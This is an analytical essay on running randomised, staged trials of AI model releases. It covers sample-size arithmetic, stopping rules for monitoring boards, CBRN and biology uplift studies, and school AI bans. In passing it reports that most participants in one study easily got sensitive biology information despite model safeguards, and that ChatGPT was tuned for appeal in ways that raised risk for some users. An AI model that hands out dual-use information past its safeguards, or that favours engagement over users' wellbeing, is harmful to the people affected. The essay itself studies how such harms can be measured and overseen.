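The developer must first fix an endpoint. Suppose it chooses the share of accounts involved in a confirmed serious incident, such as fraud or a self-harm emergency, within 60 days. The rate is now 2.0 per 1,000 accounts, and the developer hopes a new safeguard will reduce it to 1.5. The number of accounts needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is roughly

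n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Here p is 0.00175 and d is 0.0005, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.00175 × 0.99825 / 0.0005² ≈ 112,000

The trial would need about 224,000 accounts in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A popular chatbot has many times that number, but a programme for selected partners probably doesn't. If the safeguard reduced the rate only to 1.75 per 1,000, the trial would need about 960,000 accounts. Both estimates use a slightly rounded version of the formula that gave the size of a trial of methadone's effect on deaths.

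Sometimes the developer has to assign whole companies, schools or towns, because people in them share what they learn from a model. The earlier correction for similarity within groups then multiplies the number of accounts needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of accounts per group and ρ is the correlation between accounts in the same group.

| Accounts per group | ρ | Accounts per arm | Groups per arm |
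|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (individual assignment) | – | 112,000 | – |
| 100 | 0.001 | 123,000 | 1,230 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 168,000 | 335 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 670,000 | 1,340 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.23 million | 123 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 11.3 million | 1,130 |

The developer wouldn't know ρ beforehand, and a slight error in estimating it could make the trial far too small. Researchers also don't always correct for similarity within groups. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports and found that 71 gave a sample-size calculation, but only 59 made this correction. A stepped-wedge trial can need fewer groups than the table suggests, because each group also provides a comparison with itself.

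A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how large a trial of a rare outcome has to be. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Cancers that appeared between screenings affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. According to The ASCO Post, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.70 fewer cases per 1,000 with AI to 0.28 more. The researchers would have needed about 600,000 women in each arm to reliably detect a true difference of 0.21 per 1,000.

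But they mainly wanted to know whether AI was worse than the usual method by more than a set margin, and they could rule that out. A developer releasing a more capable model would often want to know, similarly, whether the new model is appreciably more harmful than the old one. The developer would have to state the margin in advance, because almost any model would pass if the margin were generous.

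### Who can stop the rollout

Drug trials often have an independent monitoring board, which sees the results for each group while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. A board for a model release should have the power to stop the rollout, not just recommend it. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do this job if the companies gave them that power.

The board also needs a stopping rule, because random variation will sometimes make a harmless model look dangerous. If the board checks the data five times and stops whenever the difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless release. The board can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at early checks.

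Suppose the board first checks after 28,000 accounts in each arm have completed their 60 days, and finds 56 incidents among accounts on the old model. Under a strict rule, which chance alone would trigger about once in 1,000 checks, the board would stop the release if accounts on the new model had 97 or more incidents. Under the usual 5% rule, it would stop the release at 79. The strict rule makes sense for a medicine that patients urgently need, but a false alarm about a chatbot might only delay the release by a few weeks, so the board could reasonably choose the lower threshold.

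Some harms take longer than 60 days to appear, so the developer should keep counting them after release. It could leave a small, randomly chosen share of accounts on the old model for a year and continue comparing the two groups. It should also collect reports from banks, hospitals and police, because its own records don't cover people who switch to another company's model.

### What companies have tried

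No frontier developer appears to have published results from a staged release that randomly assigned access and measured harm as an outcome, and no regulator appears to have required such a release. Companies have run or supported smaller experiments. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a preregistered randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The resulting paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), looks mainly at the voice feature. The trial compared ways of using a product that was already public, so its results couldn't inform the decision to release it.

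Amazon came closer to using a trial to decide about a release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 527 participants only wrote plans. Some used the model, and others used just ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

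The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale. The model met that threshold for one of the four types of weapon. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the revised model no longer met the threshold when retested. The company therefore had an outcome to measure, a threshold and a response to a bad result before release. The study balanced its groups by experience with AI but doesn't describe assigning people at random. Amazon employees also led the study of Amazon's own model.

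### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Randomised studies have also tested whether access to models helps beginners do biological work that could be misused. The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted standard laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous work.

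Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main endpoint, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect, and would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

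*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study was small. Ten people alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and another 47 mostly did one task each.

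The two results are compatible, because knowing how to do laboratory work is different from being able to do it. A company that tested only answers on a computer would probably overestimate the immediate danger from novices, and one that tested only finished laboratory work might miss progress towards that danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do. Neither study can show that today's models are safe, since both used models from around mid-2025.

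A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial published lessons from it through METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. The researcher thinks testing every release this way is unrealistic, and proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. That would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it wouldn't work for models whose weights have been released. Companies should also develop the safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and decide which results would trigger their use.

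### What school bans could teach

Schools offer a safer place to compare abstinence with managed use. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, have now restricted AI twice. They first blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

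In September 2026 New York City's public schools began a one-year pause on generative AI use by pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The pause affects about 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the district's total, according to Gould (2026) in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. High schools may still use AI in limited ways. Los Angeles blocked AI on every pupil's district laptop and tablet, which surprised the school board, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

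These restrictions apply to users, so they are closer to abstinence-based drug programmes than to a halt in training. School officials also have little evidence to guide them. Walker, Fesler and colleagues' *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026) found only 52 studies that could reliably separate cause from effect, in a collection of 1,686 papers. The review concludes that AI is more likely to help when pupils use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them. Neither use helped consistently, and no study shows whether any gains last.

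As in the drug trials, the result can depend on which endpoint is chosen. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a programming study in which people did far better while using AI, but no better on a test without it straight afterwards. In another study, 572 students had a short Esperanto lesson. Those who could use ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those who couldn't, and scored no differently on an unassisted exam. A company selling AI to schools could truthfully advertise the improvement during practice, but a school would care more about the later test.

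Los Angeles blocked every pupil at once, and New York divided pupils by age, so neither can compare similar pupils with and without access. New York could make that comparison when its pause ends by letting schools start using AI in random order and giving all pupils the same unassisted test each term. Some schools might allow AI only for explanations and practice, while others allowed wider use.

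Suppose the city wanted to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a small but useful change in test scores. With individual assignment, it would need about 16/0.1², or 1,600 pupils in each arm. If it assigned whole schools, tested 100 pupils in each and found a ρ of 0.1, it would need about 17,400 pupils in 175 schools per arm. The pause covers about 17 times as many pupils as those two arms combined.

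*What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026) points out that pupils can still use AI at home. The trial would therefore measure the effect of a school ban, not of complete abstinence. If home use halved the difference between the arms, the city would need four times as many pupils to detect it. But a school district can only control what happens at school, so it needs to know the effect of a school ban.

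### Objections to randomising access

People who apply for early access can agree to take part in a trial, but the victims of fraud or cyberattacks carried out with the model can't. Randomly assigning access adds little risk for these victims if the developer would have released the model anyway, and it may reduce the risk by making half the applicants wait. Running a trial doesn't justify releasing a model that the developer would otherwise have held back. A developer also shouldn't withhold a safeguard that it already knows works just to have a comparison group. Activists raised a similar objection to the Anchorage needle trial.

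Researchers can protect the participants themselves more easily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study that the UK AI Security Institute approved, gave every participant a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers. They pressed it only for technical problems.

Spillover between groups is harder to prevent. Someone with access can share the model's answers with someone who is waiting, or use the model to attack them. People who lose the draw can also turn to a rival's model. This makes the groups more alike, so the trial may show no difference even when the new model has made everyone worse off. Assigning access by whole town or company reduces the problem but requires many more accounts, and it doesn't work for cyberattacks, which aren't confined to one town or company.

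A developer may also fear that rivals will release their models while it waits for results. If it is limiting access anyway, choosing who gets access by lot adds almost no delay. Anthropic took about two months to go from the restricted release of Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class, long enough to follow accounts for 60 days. A stepped-wedge trial with five two-week periods would take ten weeks, within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for his speed limit. For a developer that would otherwise release to everyone at once, the trial would delay full release by that long, and the developer would probably accept the delay only if the law required its rivals to wait too.

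Companies might choose endpoints that make their products look good. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to appeal to more people and made it riskier for some of them. A trial that measured only how often people came back could have counted that change as a success. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes measure engagement because health is harder to track, and that AI conferences don't require them to register their plans in advance. A regulator or the monitoring board should choose the main endpoint, and the developer should publish it before the draw. The endpoint should cover total harm as well as harm per account, because a safer model could still cause more harm overall if it attracts many more users.

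Trials cannot practically measure changes in very rare harms. To detect a fall from 1 in a million accounts to 1 in 2 million, a trial would need about 48 million accounts in each arm. Nobody should try to collect that evidence for a harm that could kill millions of people. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as the laboratory tasks, and argue about how well these predict the real danger. A trial among customers also provides no evidence about what a model might do inside the company that built it.

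### What each side would need before the next stage

Neither side appears to have said exactly which trial results would satisfy it, but their general positions suggest some requirements.

| Next stage | Supporter of managed deployment | Supporter of a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to a finished model | Harm no higher than with the old model, within a margin fixed in advance | The same, and independent agreement that the model is below the dangerous level |
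| Release of the weights | Acceptable results with the safeguards removed, because users can remove them | For a very capable model, probably no trial result would be enough |
| Training a more capable model | Progress in safety that matches the progress in capabilities | A reliable way to show beforehand that the new model will be safe |

The two sides disagree most about training, where customer trials help least. No number of customer accounts without problems could provide the science of safety that Westover wants.

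Supporters of a moratorium and supporters of managed deployment could agree to the same trial of wider access to a finished model and still disagree about when to stop it. In the example with 56 incidents on the old model, a moratorium supporter would probably want the board to stop the release at 79 or fewer incidents on the new one. A company with rivals close behind would prefer to set the limit at 97.
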